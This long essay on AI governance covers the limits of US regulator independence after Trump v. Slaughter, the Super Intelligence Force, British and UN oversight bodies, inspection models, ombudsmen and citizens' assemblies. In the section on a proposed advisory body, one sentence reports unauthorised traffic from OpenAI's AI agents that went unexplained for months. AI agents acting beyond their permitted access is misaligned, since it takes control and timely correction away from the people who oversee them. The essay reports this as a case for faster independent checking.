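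An AI regulator would have to do at least one of these things to be much use. If Congress created an agency to license frontier models and fine their developers, the president could almost certainly dismiss its leaders for opening an investigation he disliked. The self-regulatory organisation that Thomas proposes would have the same problem, because a federal agency would supervise it.

Roberts also made a democratic argument. An agency freed from the president is still subject to politics, he wrote, and often depends more on Congress. Voters who dislike a decision can punish a president for it but can't vote out a commissioner. This is a fair description of a drawback of independence, but it assumes that voters know what happened. A president who quietly has an investigation dropped may never have to defend that decision.

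Justice Sonia Sotomayor's dissent pointed out that the Constitution has no general provision on removing officials, and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887. She also asked why the Federal Reserve should be exempt. On the same day, the justices ruled for Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says the decision upheld the governors' protection because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, calls it a narrow ruling that the administration had failed to let Cook argue her case. On either reading, a new AI agency would struggle to claim the same exemption, since the Federal Reserve's history goes back to the national banks of the early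 republic.

Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, described the most worrying consequence for AI. He wrote that agencies have lost their independence but kept their powers, so "the President can effectively exercise all those powers too". The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* (2026), which is scathing about the majority, calls this the starkest account of the ruling's practical effects. Gorsuch also doubted that Congress could easily take the powers back, because a president would probably veto a bill to do so.

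Suppose Congress gave an AI regulator the power to suspend any model it considered dangerous. A president could tell the regulator to suspend the models of a company that had funded his opponents, and to leave his supporters' models alone. The company could go to court, but it might lose months of business before a judge decided the case. People who want a powerful American regulator to stop political manipulation may therefore be creating a new tool for it.

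Congress still has some ways to limit a president's control of an agency. The Congressional Research Service mentions Senate approval of appointments, a minimum number of members for any decision, and voting rules that require more than a bare majority. If a five-member agency needed four votes to act, three members from the president's party could not suspend an AI model on their own.

But the president could dismiss the other two members, and then the agency could not act. Similarly, the National Labor Relations Board spent most of 2025 without enough members to decide cases after Trump dismissed a member. Such rules can keep a president from using an agency against his opponents, but they also make it easier for him to disable the agency.

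The ruling still lets Congress set up independent bodies to help with its own work, and a body that only investigates and informs Congress might not count as exercising executive power. A new federal body on AI could therefore probably be protected from the president or give orders to companies, but not both. States can design their agencies differently because the ruling concerns the federal government. A state regulator's protection would matter less, though, if Congress overrode the laws she enforces, as the FRONTIER Act would in several areas.

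### The Super Intelligence Force

The body that now coordinates US policy on AI has no independence from the president and does not claim any. Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after the White House accord. It reports to him and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Its four leaders all hold other government posts:

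- Jay Clayton, the chair, is the Director of National Intelligence.
- Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC.
- Emil Michael is the Pentagon's chief technology officer.
- Scott Kupor runs the Office of Personnel Management, which handles federal employment.

The wider membership includes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

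The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the Force commissioned a study of AI risks from the president's science advisers but did not discuss new laws or rules. Michael is to build a system through which companies would warn the government early about hacks, security breaches and other problems, and the Force will consider whether the law should require these warnings. Its leaders have already told companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification".

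A small group of senior officials can act faster than a new agency, and its members have powers from their other jobs. Ferguson's FTC can demand documents from a company and sue it, and Clayton has access to intelligence that no outside auditor would see. The Force has promised to consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, and its report is supposed to cover civil liberties. Two Democratic members of Congress are unconvinced. Lori Trahan, who helped draft the Great American AI Act, objects that the Force lacks a lasting strategy authorised by Congress. Josh Gottheimer wonders whether it will produce concrete protections or only publicity.

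The Force is still unsuitable for checking the government. The section of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on updating policy for the government's own AI gives work to both the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence, so Clayton and Michael would be examining their own departments. Kupor used to be a managing partner at Andreessen Horowitz, whose founders are prominent donors to the campaign for lighter regulation. The public has no independent member to rely on if he favours the industry, though his old job is not evidence that he will.

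### Britain's institute and its missing powers

The UK AI Security Institute is the best-funded government agency that regularly evaluates the most powerful models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The British government founded it in 2023, and it is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It tests models before release under voluntary agreements with developers, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It has no legal power to demand access to a model or block its release.

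On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the institute test it first, although American testers had seen it. Later that month the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their newest models until US authorities had examined them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director, citing Politico's sources. A senior US official told Politico the reason was that "they're American companies".

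Reports differ on whether the White House was also behind the earlier refusal. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 at the White House's request. ITPro says the reported request concerned models that came out three weeks later. According to Bloomberg, Anthropic gave the institute no explanation.

Washington lifted the block in October after the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against it. On 12 October he announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. When reporters asked whether the access would last, he said a country that depends on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

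The institute lost its usual access within weeks even though it had done nothing wrong. It therefore has a reason to avoid annoying two governments and several companies. A harsh report on an American model could upset the developer, the White House, or British ministers who had just spent political effort on regaining access. Nothing suggests that the institute has softened a report for this reason, but its findings would be easier to trust if the law guaranteed its access.

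In September 2026 Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, whose members come from both Houses, called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single statutory body to oversee AI. A statute could give that body a right to inspect models and a penalty for companies that refused. British law has no equivalent of *Trump v. Slaughter*, so Parliament could also protect the body's leaders as strongly as it liked. (A later Parliament could remove the protection just as freely.)

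British law would still have limited force over American companies. If it required a developer to hand over a model that the White House wanted withheld, the company would have to disobey one government or stop selling the model in Britain. Companies would probably take a rule from the European Union more seriously, because its market is larger.

### The United Nations' scientific panel

A body that many countries create together should depend less on any one of them. The UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence to give governments an assessment of the evidence on AI. The secretary-general shortlists candidates, and member states appoint the panel. Its 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. Its named funders are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private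 fund whose money came from the technology industry.

Tucker, Dignum and colleagues at Umeå University in Sweden argue that the panel's first report, from the summer of 2026, does not establish the panel's independence. The report lists the donors but not the amounts or conditions of their donations, and it includes no declarations of members' interests. Readers also can't tell whether governments may change the panel's reports before publication, as they can with the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which they approve line by line. The UN office that serves as the AI panel's secretariat has its own policy aims.

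Other criticisms concern the report's contents. The report warns that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems, but it relies heavily on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. It gives more space to catastrophic risks than to the everyday harms of existing systems, and doesn't explain how the panel ranked them. Part of the panel's job is to record scientific disagreement, but the report mostly presents a broad consensus with a note that "no member endorses every point".

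Tucker and colleagues say that this is not evidence of capture, and they don't doubt the members' integrity. They want itemised declarations of interest, a committee to handle conflicts of interest, published records of how the panel reached its conclusions, and pooled funding that no donor can link to a particular report. Dignum discloses that she sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel.

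A defender of the panel could reasonably answer that the report was preliminary and that the next one could easily include declarations of interest. Developers also produce much of the evidence on frontier models because nobody else has the same access. The panel could still mark which findings came from developers so that readers could discount them. Independence from governments would be harder to secure, because governments choose the panel's members and some of them pay for its work.

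### Inspectors on the nuclear model

A scientific panel can only advise. Some governments and scientists want an international agency that could also send inspectors. Finland, Norway and others have backed such a plan, and about 400 scientists supported it in an October 2026 letter. The usual comparison is with the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons.

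The nuclear agency's inspections work like a stocktake. A country that has given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty declares what nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors visit those places, weigh and sample the material, and install seals and cameras. They look for a shortfall large enough to matter, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one bomb. If the figures don't match and the country won't explain why, the agency's board of 35 governments can report it to the UN Security Council.

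AI differs from nuclear material in ways that make each of these steps harder:

- Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but a trained AI model is a file that someone can copy onto a few disks. Computer chips are a better target, because only a few factories make the most advanced ones and the largest data centres are hard to hide. Running a finished model takes far less hardware than training it, though, so a stolen copy could escape the count.
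- Uranium for most power stations is enriched to about 5% and uranium for bombs to about 90%, so a measurement helps to tell them apart. The same AI model can help one person to repair a bank's software and another to break into it.
- An inspector who measures plutonium doesn't need to learn how to build a bomb. One who examines an AI model closely may learn things that a rival developer or army would pay a great deal for.

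The treaty also exempts the five nuclear-armed states it recognises (the United States, Russia, China, France and Britain) from full inspections. Under an AI treaty with similar exemptions, nearly every country would face full inspections except the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are. Finland and Norway have no frontier developer, so they give up little by offering their support.

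The nuclear agency's stocktakes can also miss what a government hides. Until 1991, its inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared sites while Iraq pursued a secret weapons programme elsewhere. Governments responded by drafting an extra agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but each country can choose whether to sign it.

### When North Korea refused

A government can keep inspectors out even when a binding agreement requires it to admit them. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and began admitting inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1992. It declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single operation, but the inspectors' samples suggested that it had separated plutonium several times. In February 1993 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, where it suspected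 that stored waste would show which account was correct.

North Korea said the sites were military, refused to let inspectors in, and announced in March that it would leave the treaty. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council, which called on it to comply but imposed no penalty. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze that let inspectors watch the reactor but postponed any visit to the two sites. North Korea expelled the inspectors at the end of 2002, left the treaty within weeks and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

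The inspectors did part of their job very well. They caught a false declaration without entering the sites in question, and governments had more than 13 years' warning before the test. But the agency couldn't make anyone act on the warning. Enforcement depended on the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a penalty.

If an AI agency reported violations to the UN Security Council, the United States or China could veto any penalty. The governments that founded the agency could use a different penalty, such as cutting off sales of advanced chips to countries that refused inspection. This might persuade a country that imports its chips, but it would have little effect on the United States, whose companies design most advanced chips.

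### Should anyone else have a say over American AI?

The US government rejects global oversight in principle. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. In February 2026 it voted against appointing the UN panel's members. Trump has said that "globalist" organisations should not interfere in the development of American models, according to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026).

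This position has a good argument behind it. Americans can vote out a president who regulates AI badly, but they could not vote out the head of a world agency, and many of the governments that would help choose that person do not hold free elections. Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", is as hard for a UN official to answer as for a panel of economists. Inspectors might pass secrets to rival countries. A country that obeyed strict limits might also fall behind one that secretly ignored them, with serious military consequences. And a bad rule from a world agency would harm every country at once, whereas separate national rules let governments learn from each other's mistakes.

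The case for global oversight also starts from democracy. An American model can affect people in Kenya or Portugal who have no vote in American elections. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off two models worldwide, foreign users had no say. Each government also has a reason to go easy on its own developers if it expects other countries to do the same. An agreement with inspectors to verify compliance would let governments all be stricter without trusting each other. The UK's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI and plans to make this the main focus of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies. Several technology executives have also called for a coordinated approach, although one set of rules would be cheaper for their companies than dozens.

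The two sides are partly arguing about different bodies. The objection about voters is very strong against an agency that could give orders to people in every country, but much weaker against inspectors who can only check promises that an elected government chose to make and report what they find. The worry about secrets applies to both. A government that expects its own companies to stay ahead has little to gain from inspections, but one that fears a rival's models might accept inspectors at home in exchange for inspectors abroad.

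### Investigating a government's own misuse

Suppose a ministry uses AI to select its critics for tax audits. Most public bodies that oversee AI could do very little about it. The US Government Accountability Office and the Dutch Data Protection Authority could do more, though neither was designed for AI.

| Body | To whom does it answer? | Could it investigate the ministry? | Could it order the ministry to stop? |
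|---|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission | The president, who can dismiss its members | No, it deals with businesses | No |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Only if he allowed it | No, it makes recommendations |
| UK AI Security Institute | British ministers | Only with their agreement | No |
| UN scientific panel | The General Assembly | It could discuss evidence that others had found | No |
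| International inspectors | The governments that join | Only if the treaty covered it and the state let them in | No, they could report it |
| US Government Accountability Office | Congress | Yes, though it may have to fight for records | No |
| Dutch Data Protection Authority | The courts can overturn its decisions | Yes, if personal data were involved | Yes, and it could fine the ministry |

The US Justice Department announced an AI task force in November 2026. According to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, it is meant to prevent misuse by foreign states, international criminal groups, and individuals or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct. The list doesn't mention misuse by the US government, though an American official who broke the law might count as an individual. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before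 they open an AI case. It will be led by the attorney general, whom the president appoints, or by people the attorney general designates, so a prosecutor who suspected the White House might have to alert its allies first.

Federal departments have internal watchdogs called inspectors general, who can examine how their own department uses AI. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. In September, a federal judge ruled that he had broken the law by not giving Congress notice and reasons, but she did not reinstate them.

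The Government Accountability Office is better protected because it works for Congress. Its head serves for 15 years, and the president can't dismiss him. The office can examine how federal departments use AI and publish what it finds, and *Trump v. Slaughter* left that kind of body alone. But it has had trouble obtaining records from the White House. In 2002 it sued to learn whom Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force had met while drafting policy, and a federal judge dismissed the case. Congress confirmed in 2017 that the office may sue for agencies' records. A White House body that met AI companies in private could still resist handing over its records, and the dispute might outlast the policy.

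The Dutch Data Protection Authority has already done most of what the imaginary case requires. The Netherlands' tax administration had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It used applicants' nationality as one factor in a system that automatically marked some claims as risky. The authority investigated, found the practice discriminatory and unlawful, and fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021.

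The authority could do this partly because the Dutch government doesn't control all of the rules that protect it. EU law requires every member state to have an independent data protection authority, to give it adequate resources, and to dismiss its members only for serious misconduct or if they no longer qualify for the job. To get a more compliant regulator, a Dutch government would have to break EU law, as Hungary did, or persuade other countries to change it. EU law is a modest version of the higher authority that some people want over governments, and it exists because the member governments agreed to it in advance.

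It also has limits. The law covers personal data, so it would not apply to a government's use of AI to draft misleading laws, and it exempts national security. The fine moved money from one public account to another, years after many of the families had lost their savings or their homes. The most serious political penalty came from outside the regulator. Journalists and a few members of parliament had pursued the scandal for years, a parliamentary inquiry condemned the government's conduct in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month.

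## Can a body with no power to command restrain those who have it?

The Dutch parliamentary inquiry into the childcare benefits scandal had no power to fine officials, dismiss ministers or repay families, but its report led the cabinet to resign a month later. Two months after the resignation, voters again gave Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party the most seats, and he stayed in office.

### How advice can bind

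Exposure works when somebody else has power but lacks information, provided they care about what is revealed. A report that a company hid a failed safety test doesn't itself stop the company, but a customer may cancel a contract, a court may hear a claim, or a legislator may have the evidence to call a hearing.

Advice can also set a standard before a dispute arises. In Sweden, a council of senior judges, the Lagrådet, gives a public opinion on whether a proposed law is sound. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) notes that the council can't stop a bill, but a government that goes ahead against its opinion has to do so openly. Without a standard, a minister can say that nobody told him the bill was defective.

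Officials and employees can use advice as grounds for refusing an order. In Britain, the most senior civil servant in a department answers personally to Parliament for its spending. If a minister wants her to spend money in a way she considers improper or wasteful, she can refuse until he gives her a written direction. The direction makes him responsible for the decision, and copies go to the head of the National Audit Office and a committee of MPs. An engineer at an AI company has no such procedure, but a published rule would still help her, because she could point to it instead of saying that a release made her uneasy. The company could dismiss her anyway, although skilled engineers are expensive to replace.

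Advisers get their standing from different places, and this affects how easily others can put pressure on them.

| | The papacy | Body proposed in *Who Can Say No?* | Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman | Ireland's 2016–18 Citizens' Assembly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Cardinals, nearly all of whom earlier popes chose | The proposal does not name anyone to choose the first members | The monarch, after the government nominates and MPs approve | A polling company recruited the members; the government chose the chair |
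| Who pays it? | Donors, and the Vatican's property and investments | Participating AI companies and investors, through a pool | The public | The public |
| What can it see? | What people tell it or publish | Written answers from the organisations it judges | Documents and witnesses, but not Cabinet papers | Experts, campaigners and public submissions |
| What can it compel? | Nothing outside the Church | Nothing | Evidence, but not a remedy | Nothing, though the government had to respond |
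| Who can remove its members? | Nobody can remove a pope | A majority of the other members | The monarch, if both Houses of Parliament ask | It disbanded when its work ended |

### A pope's advice on AI

Leo XIV (2026), in *Magnifica Humanitas*, argues that a more moral AI is not enough if a few people determine its morality. This is a fair objection to a company that trains a model on its own idea of good conduct, however sincere, and equally to a panel of wise outsiders. Even if the panel's values were excellent, everyone else would still be living with values that a few people had picked.

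The encyclical also restates subsidiarity, a principle of Catholic social teaching. Higher authorities should help lower ones that can't cope, but not take over what those can do for themselves. A school, for example, could decide whether its pupils use a chatbot, while a model able to attack power grids in several countries would need oversight by a wider authority. The principle doesn't specify who decides that a lower body has failed. Advocates of a higher authority over AI say that legislatures can't cope, and most legislatures would disagree.

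The chapter on these principles closes with an "examen", or examination of conscience, for the Church, and Leo XIV admits that there have been abuses within it. Bishops in many countries moved priests accused of abusing children to new parishes. Outsiders exposed much of this, including *Boston Globe* reporters in 2002, an Australian royal commission that finished in 2017 and a Pennsylvania grand jury in 2018. The commission and the grand jury could demand the Church's files. Leo deserves more trust for admitting the abuses than he would if he denied them, but the history is also good evidence that a religious body can teach morals for centuries and still need someone with legal powers to examine its conduct.

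For about four centuries, the Church employed an official known as the devil's advocate to argue against each candidate for sainthood. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that after John Paul II stripped the office of its power in 1983, he canonised more saints than any earlier pope. They take this as a sign of what happens when nobody's job is to object. But John Paul also wanted more saints and had simplified the rest of the procedure, so the change to the office can explain only part of the increase.

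### What did Anthropic want from the Vatican?

At the encyclical's launch, Chris Olah of Anthropic rejected the idea that computer scientists are the best people to handle AI. Deciding what character a model should have, he argued, is more clearly a matter for the humanities, religion, philosophy and society at large. Olah named three subjects on which he wanted the Church's help:

- The world's poor. AI may displace workers on a very large scale, while a handful of rich countries develop it. He said there was no mechanism for sharing the gains globally.
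- Human flourishing. Parents already worry about their children's minds, and he did not think a laboratory could tell them what a good life with AI looks like.
- The models themselves. His team studies their internal structure and has found states that function like joy, fear and grief. He said he did not know what this meant.

*Religious Authority and the Global Conversation on Artificial Intelligence and Ethics* (Hedges, 2026) describes Olah as an atheist whose presence, according to insiders, signalled that the pope was serious about engaging the wider world. Brian Patrick Green, a technology ethicist quoted in the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *Why is AI Company Anthropic Helping Launch Pope Leo XIV's Encyclical?*, thought Olah was probably the right choice from the industry.

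The obvious objection is that a company gains prestige from appearing beside the pope, even if it changes nothing afterwards. The Decoder's *At the launch of Pope Leo XIV's encyclical* called one part of the speech "true to Anthropic's brand", referring to Olah's suggestion that language models might be more than statistical systems. A developer who says this to a Vatican audience may be sincere, but he is also promoting his product.

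The Church also gained, since people who would never read an encyclical heard about this one. The text is dated ten days before the launch, so Olah's speech can't have softened it, although earlier conversations might have. The objection would be much weaker if the Church refused money from AI companies, disclosed its meetings with them and criticised them by name when they fell short. A company would then take some risk by sharing a stage with the pope.

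### Did an encyclical raise Australian wages?

In 1891, Pope Leo XIII published *Rerum Novarum*, an encyclical on capital and labour. He defended private property and trade unions, rejected socialism, and argued that a wage had to be enough to support a thrifty worker, even if the worker had agreed to less. Some Australians credit him with their country's minimum wage.

A 1906 law taxed Australian-made farm machinery unless the maker paid "fair and reasonable" wages. The next year the harvester maker Hugh Victor McKay asked the Court of Conciliation and Arbitration for an exemption. The court's president, Henry Bournes Higgins, chose McKay's from 112 applications as a test case because the factory was large and the application would be strongly contested. According to a lecture published by Australian Catholic University (2017), Parliament had not defined "fair and reasonable", and Higgins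 complained that it had left him to settle a political question.

Higgins spent 20 days on the case. He asked what a worker needed as "a human being living in a civilized community", reasoning that Parliament would not have needed to pass a law if it had meant the market wage. He invited the lawyers to suggest another standard, but they had none. Workers' wives gave evidence about the cost of rent and food. McKay's unskilled men earned at most six shillings a day, and Higgins decided that a fair wage was seven. According to the Parliamentary Education Office's *Harvester Judgement*, this was meant to keep a man, his wife and three children in "frugal comfort".

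McKay refused to pay the tax, and in 1908 the High Court held the law unconstitutional. Museums Victoria notes that Higgins nevertheless applied the same reasoning in later cases, and his ruling became a benchmark. By the 1920s the minimum wage covered most of the Australian workforce, according to the Fair Work Commission, the present wage tribunal. But women had a lower minimum until 1972, and Aboriginal stockmen were outside the system until 1966.

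The Australian Catholic Bishops Conference says that *Rerum Novarum* influenced Higgins. Former prime minister Bob Hawke and former High Court judge Michael Kirby have made similar claims, and a Catholic employment council relied on both men in a submission on wages, according to The Record's *Harvester minimum wage case commemorated and invoked on its 110th anniversary*. Blackburn (1996), in *The Living Wage in Australia*, calls the living wage a "secularization" of Catholic ethics.

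The best direct evidence that the encyclical influenced Higgins is the phrase "reasonable and frugal comfort", which appears in the English version the bishops quote and is very close to Higgins's own words. The translation used in the university lecture refers only to "a frugal and well-behaved wage-earner", so the match depends on which version Higgins had read, if he had read any. He was a Protestant clergyman's son who had Catholic friends through his support for Irish home rule. The lecturer, a Jesuit with every reason to welcome the connection, thought Higgins would have agreed with the pope but added, "I would need more evidence to establish causation."

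Seven shillings also had a secular source. Unions had campaigned for years over wages, and seven shillings was already the minimum on public works. Hawke traced the encyclical's influence further back, to the convention vote of 22 to 19 that gave the federal parliament power over large industrial disputes. The margin was three votes, so a small influence could have mattered, but in making this claim Hawke didn't identify a delegate who changed his mind because of the pope.

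The causal link is therefore plausible but weak. *Rerum Novarum* probably helped to make the idea of a living wage respectable, including among non-Catholics. Putting the idea into practice required a court with legal power and a judge willing to use it. That took 16 years, and an AI company can release many generations of models in that time.

### A body that only reads answers

Rosenbacke and colleagues want something faster. They ask every AI developer, investor, government and large user of AI to answer three questions in public. Who inside the organisation can stop a system, and who is accountable for letting it go ahead? Who outside the organisation checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds new AI faster than anyone can check it?

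Companies tend to answer such questions with statements of support, so the paper requires each answer to include a named person, a date, a number that someone else can measure, and a power to stop, already used or tested. A company that has never stopped anything can still pass by admitting it.

A small independent body would read the answers and publish its judgment of each, with reasons:

- It would have five to seven members. They would come from AI safety research, public health or a similar field, institutional investment, law or supervision, and an industry that uses AI. No organisation under judgment could have a seat.
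- Participating AI companies and investors would pay into a common fund, and no contributor could supply more than 20% of it. The body would need two years' money before it published its first judgment.
- Members would serve for three years, and only a majority of the other members could remove one.
- It would issue no ratings or certificates, inspect no models and give no orders. An organisation would see the judgment first, and its reply would appear beside it.
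- If no AI company or fund had taken part after two years, the body would dissolve and say so.

The proposed body would judge named organisations, so its remit would be narrower than that of the UN's scientific panel, which assesses evidence about AI in general. For each new generation of models, it would also track how long the company took to build them and how long an independent team took to check them. The proposal to track these times is a response to a delay at OpenAI, where engineers noticed unauthorised traffic from the company's AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July.

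The funding rule is good but demanding. If five contributors paid 20% each and one left, the other four would each be paying 25%, which is above the limit. The body would have to find another contributor or shrink. Investors could fill the gap, but those who hold AI shares also lose money when a judgment goes against AI companies. The proposal also does not say who would choose the first members, a choice that mattered for years in bodies created by companies.

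The dissolution rule is weaker than it looks, because one pension fund's participation would keep the body open even if every AI company ignored it. A stricter rule would close the body unless, say, three of the largest developers had answered.

The proposal defines control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a problem, challenge a decision and stop it in time. It explicitly excludes publishing a report, so by this definition the body would not control anything. The proposal acknowledges this and calls the body part of a start, with a contract and eventually a law to follow. Until then, it relies on customers and investors. A hospital that has to defend its decisions to patients, for example, might refuse to buy from a developer that can't say who checked the model. The proposal also acknowledges that if customers don't ask who checked it, the first company to answer pays for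 governance and gets nothing in return.

Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they could gain if companies adopted the idea. They also acknowledge that their fifty historical precedents, from football referees to the public testing of British coins, illustrate the proposal rather than show that it would work.

### How often governments obey an ombudsman

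An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies and recommends remedies. Sweden created the office in 1809. An ombudsman usually can't order anyone to do anything, but has a legal right to evidence, which the proposed AI body lacks. Britain's Parliamentary Ombudsman can demand documents and question witnesses much as a High Court judge can.

Most bodies do what ombudsmen recommend. The ombudsman for English local councils and social care reports compliance above 99%. The European Ombudsman, who investigates the European Union's institutions, reported that they had followed 90% of her proposals in 2014 and 77% in 2018.

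The law helps ombudsmen get their recommendations followed. If an English council refuses to comply, the ombudsman can publish a second report and make the council pay for a notice in a local newspaper. An English appeal court ruled in 2008 that a minister needs cogent reasons to reject the Parliamentary Ombudsman's finding that his department acted badly. Most recommendations are also easy to follow. They ask for an apology, a few hundred pounds or a corrected procedure, and refusing would cause more trouble than complying. An ombudsman can therefore improve his compliance rate just by asking for less.

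Governments are far less likely to comply when a recommendation is expensive, so a compliance rate weighted by cost would be much lower than 99%. In March 2024 the Parliamentary Ombudsman found that the pensions department had been too slow to tell women born in the 1950s that their pension age was rising, and suggested paying them £1,000 to £2,950 each. That December the government apologised for the delay but refused to pay, estimating that a scheme for all of them could cost up to £10.5 billion. The ombudsman had expected a refusal and asked Parliament to intervene, but Parliament did not force the government to pay.

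In August 2017, more than three years before the Dutch benefits scandal brought down the cabinet, the National Ombudsman criticised the tax administration's treatment of 232 families whose childcare benefit it had stopped, and urged it to compensate them. The families waited more than two years for the money. Meanwhile, journalists and members of parliament used the report to press for more documents. The report helped them win the argument, but too slowly to be much use to families in debt.

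A harmful AI model could spread within days of its release, so advice about it would need to come before then, but an ombudsman normally acts only after someone complains. An AI ombudsman would be better suited to helping people whom a system had already treated badly, for instance by wrongly refusing them a benefit, and would need a statute to give it access to the records.

### Why choose people by lot?

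Lobbyists can identify a pope, an ombudsman or the members of an expert panel and try to influence them. Sortition, or choosing members by lot, prevents such targeting until the members are drawn. Athenian courts in the fourth century BC assigned jurors to cases by lot on the morning of the trial, so a rich defendant couldn't know in advance whom to bribe. A modern company can still try to influence the whole population beforehand, but that costs much more than lobbying a small panel.

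A larger random panel is also less likely to misrepresent the public by chance. Suppose 40% of the public favours very light rules for AI. A random panel of nine would have a majority for light rules 27% of the time, while a random assembly of 99 would have one only about 2% of the time. These figures assume that everyone invited agrees to come, and they don't account for capture.

Most people invited to join a citizens' assembly don't reply. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organisers wrote to 30,000 households and 1,748 people replied, slightly under 6%. A computer then selected 110 people who matched the population by age, sex, education, ethnicity, region and concern about climate change, and 108 of them took part. Matching corrects for getting too many replies from older graduates, for example, but it can't correct for differences nobody measured, such as patience with meetings. Organisers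 paid the members for their time, which makes it easier for people with little money to attend.

Members usually meet over several weekends. They hear and question experts who disagree with each other, discuss the evidence at small tables with a trained facilitator, and vote by secret ballot. Campaigners can make their case only to the whole group, where an opponent can answer it.

### An assembly that helped change a constitution

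Ireland's constitution had banned abortion in nearly all cases since 1983, and few politicians wanted to reopen the subject. In 2016 parliament asked for a citizens' assembly of 99 people, chaired by Mary Laffoy, a Supreme Court judge. The assembly spent five weekends on abortion, heard from doctors, lawyers, ethicists and campaigners on both sides, and received about 12,000 submissions from the public.

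In April 2017, 87% of the members who voted wanted to change the constitutional ban, and 64% wanted the law to allow abortion for any reason, generally up to a set point in the pregnancy. A parliamentary committee examined the proposals and largely agreed. In May 2018, 66.4% of voters repealed the ban, and parliament legalised abortion that December.

Opinion had already been moving towards reform, so Ireland might have changed its law anyway. But the assembly gave cautious politicians a reason to act, because they could say that ordinary people had heard both sides and asked for a vote. Voters remained free to disagree with an assembly, and in March 2024 they rejected two constitutional amendments on family and care, with 67.7% and 73.9% voting against, after another citizens' assembly had called for reform in the same area. The government had not used that assembly's exact wording, so voters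 were partly judging the government.

A government can also weaken what an assembly proposes. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's 150-member climate convention "without filter", but Parliament received a much weaker bill. The convention's members gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

### Two citizens' juries on AI

In early 2019, researchers in Manchester and Britain's data protection regulator asked two smaller assemblies, known as citizens' juries, how far AI should have to explain its decisions. Each had 18 members and met for five days, one in Coventry and one in Manchester. They considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and deciding whether an offender should go on a rehabilitation programme instead of to court.

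The jurors had to choose between an imaginary system that gave full explanations but made more mistakes and one that made fewer mistakes but gave no explanations. In the stroke and kidney cases, most jurors preferred accuracy. For jobs and criminal justice, they thought explanations were at least as important, since a rejected applicant might want to challenge the decision or do better next time. The regulator used the findings in writing its 2020 guidance on explaining AI decisions, in which the explanation needed depends on the setting.

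This modest success depended on the question being narrow. The jurors didn't need to know how to build a model, because the organisers had told them what each system could do. A jury deciding whether a company may release a frontier model would have to rely on contested test results. If most of those results came from the company, it could still influence the jurors through its choice of evidence, even though selecting them by lot would protect them from its lobbyists.

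### Who sets the question, and who agreed to it?

Organisers have a lot of influence over an assembly because they choose the question, the speakers, the order of the sessions and the options on the ballot. An assembly asked how to make AI companies report accidents can't easily reply that it would rather ban certain models. Organisers can also corrupt the lottery. In 2018 Ireland's assembly discovered that a recruiter had found seven replacement members through his own contacts instead of by the agreed method. The assembly removed the seven, who had joined after the votes on abortion.

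Organisers can reduce this influence by letting supporters and opponents choose the speakers jointly, allowing members to call their own witnesses, and publishing every briefing. Since 2019, the German-speaking region of Belgium has gone further by having a permanent council of 24 citizens, drawn from former assembly members, choose the questions for new assemblies. The regional parliament must debate the recommendations and explain any it rejects. Someone still has to run the lottery and fund the meetings, but a lottery is easier to check than a minister's choice of advisers.

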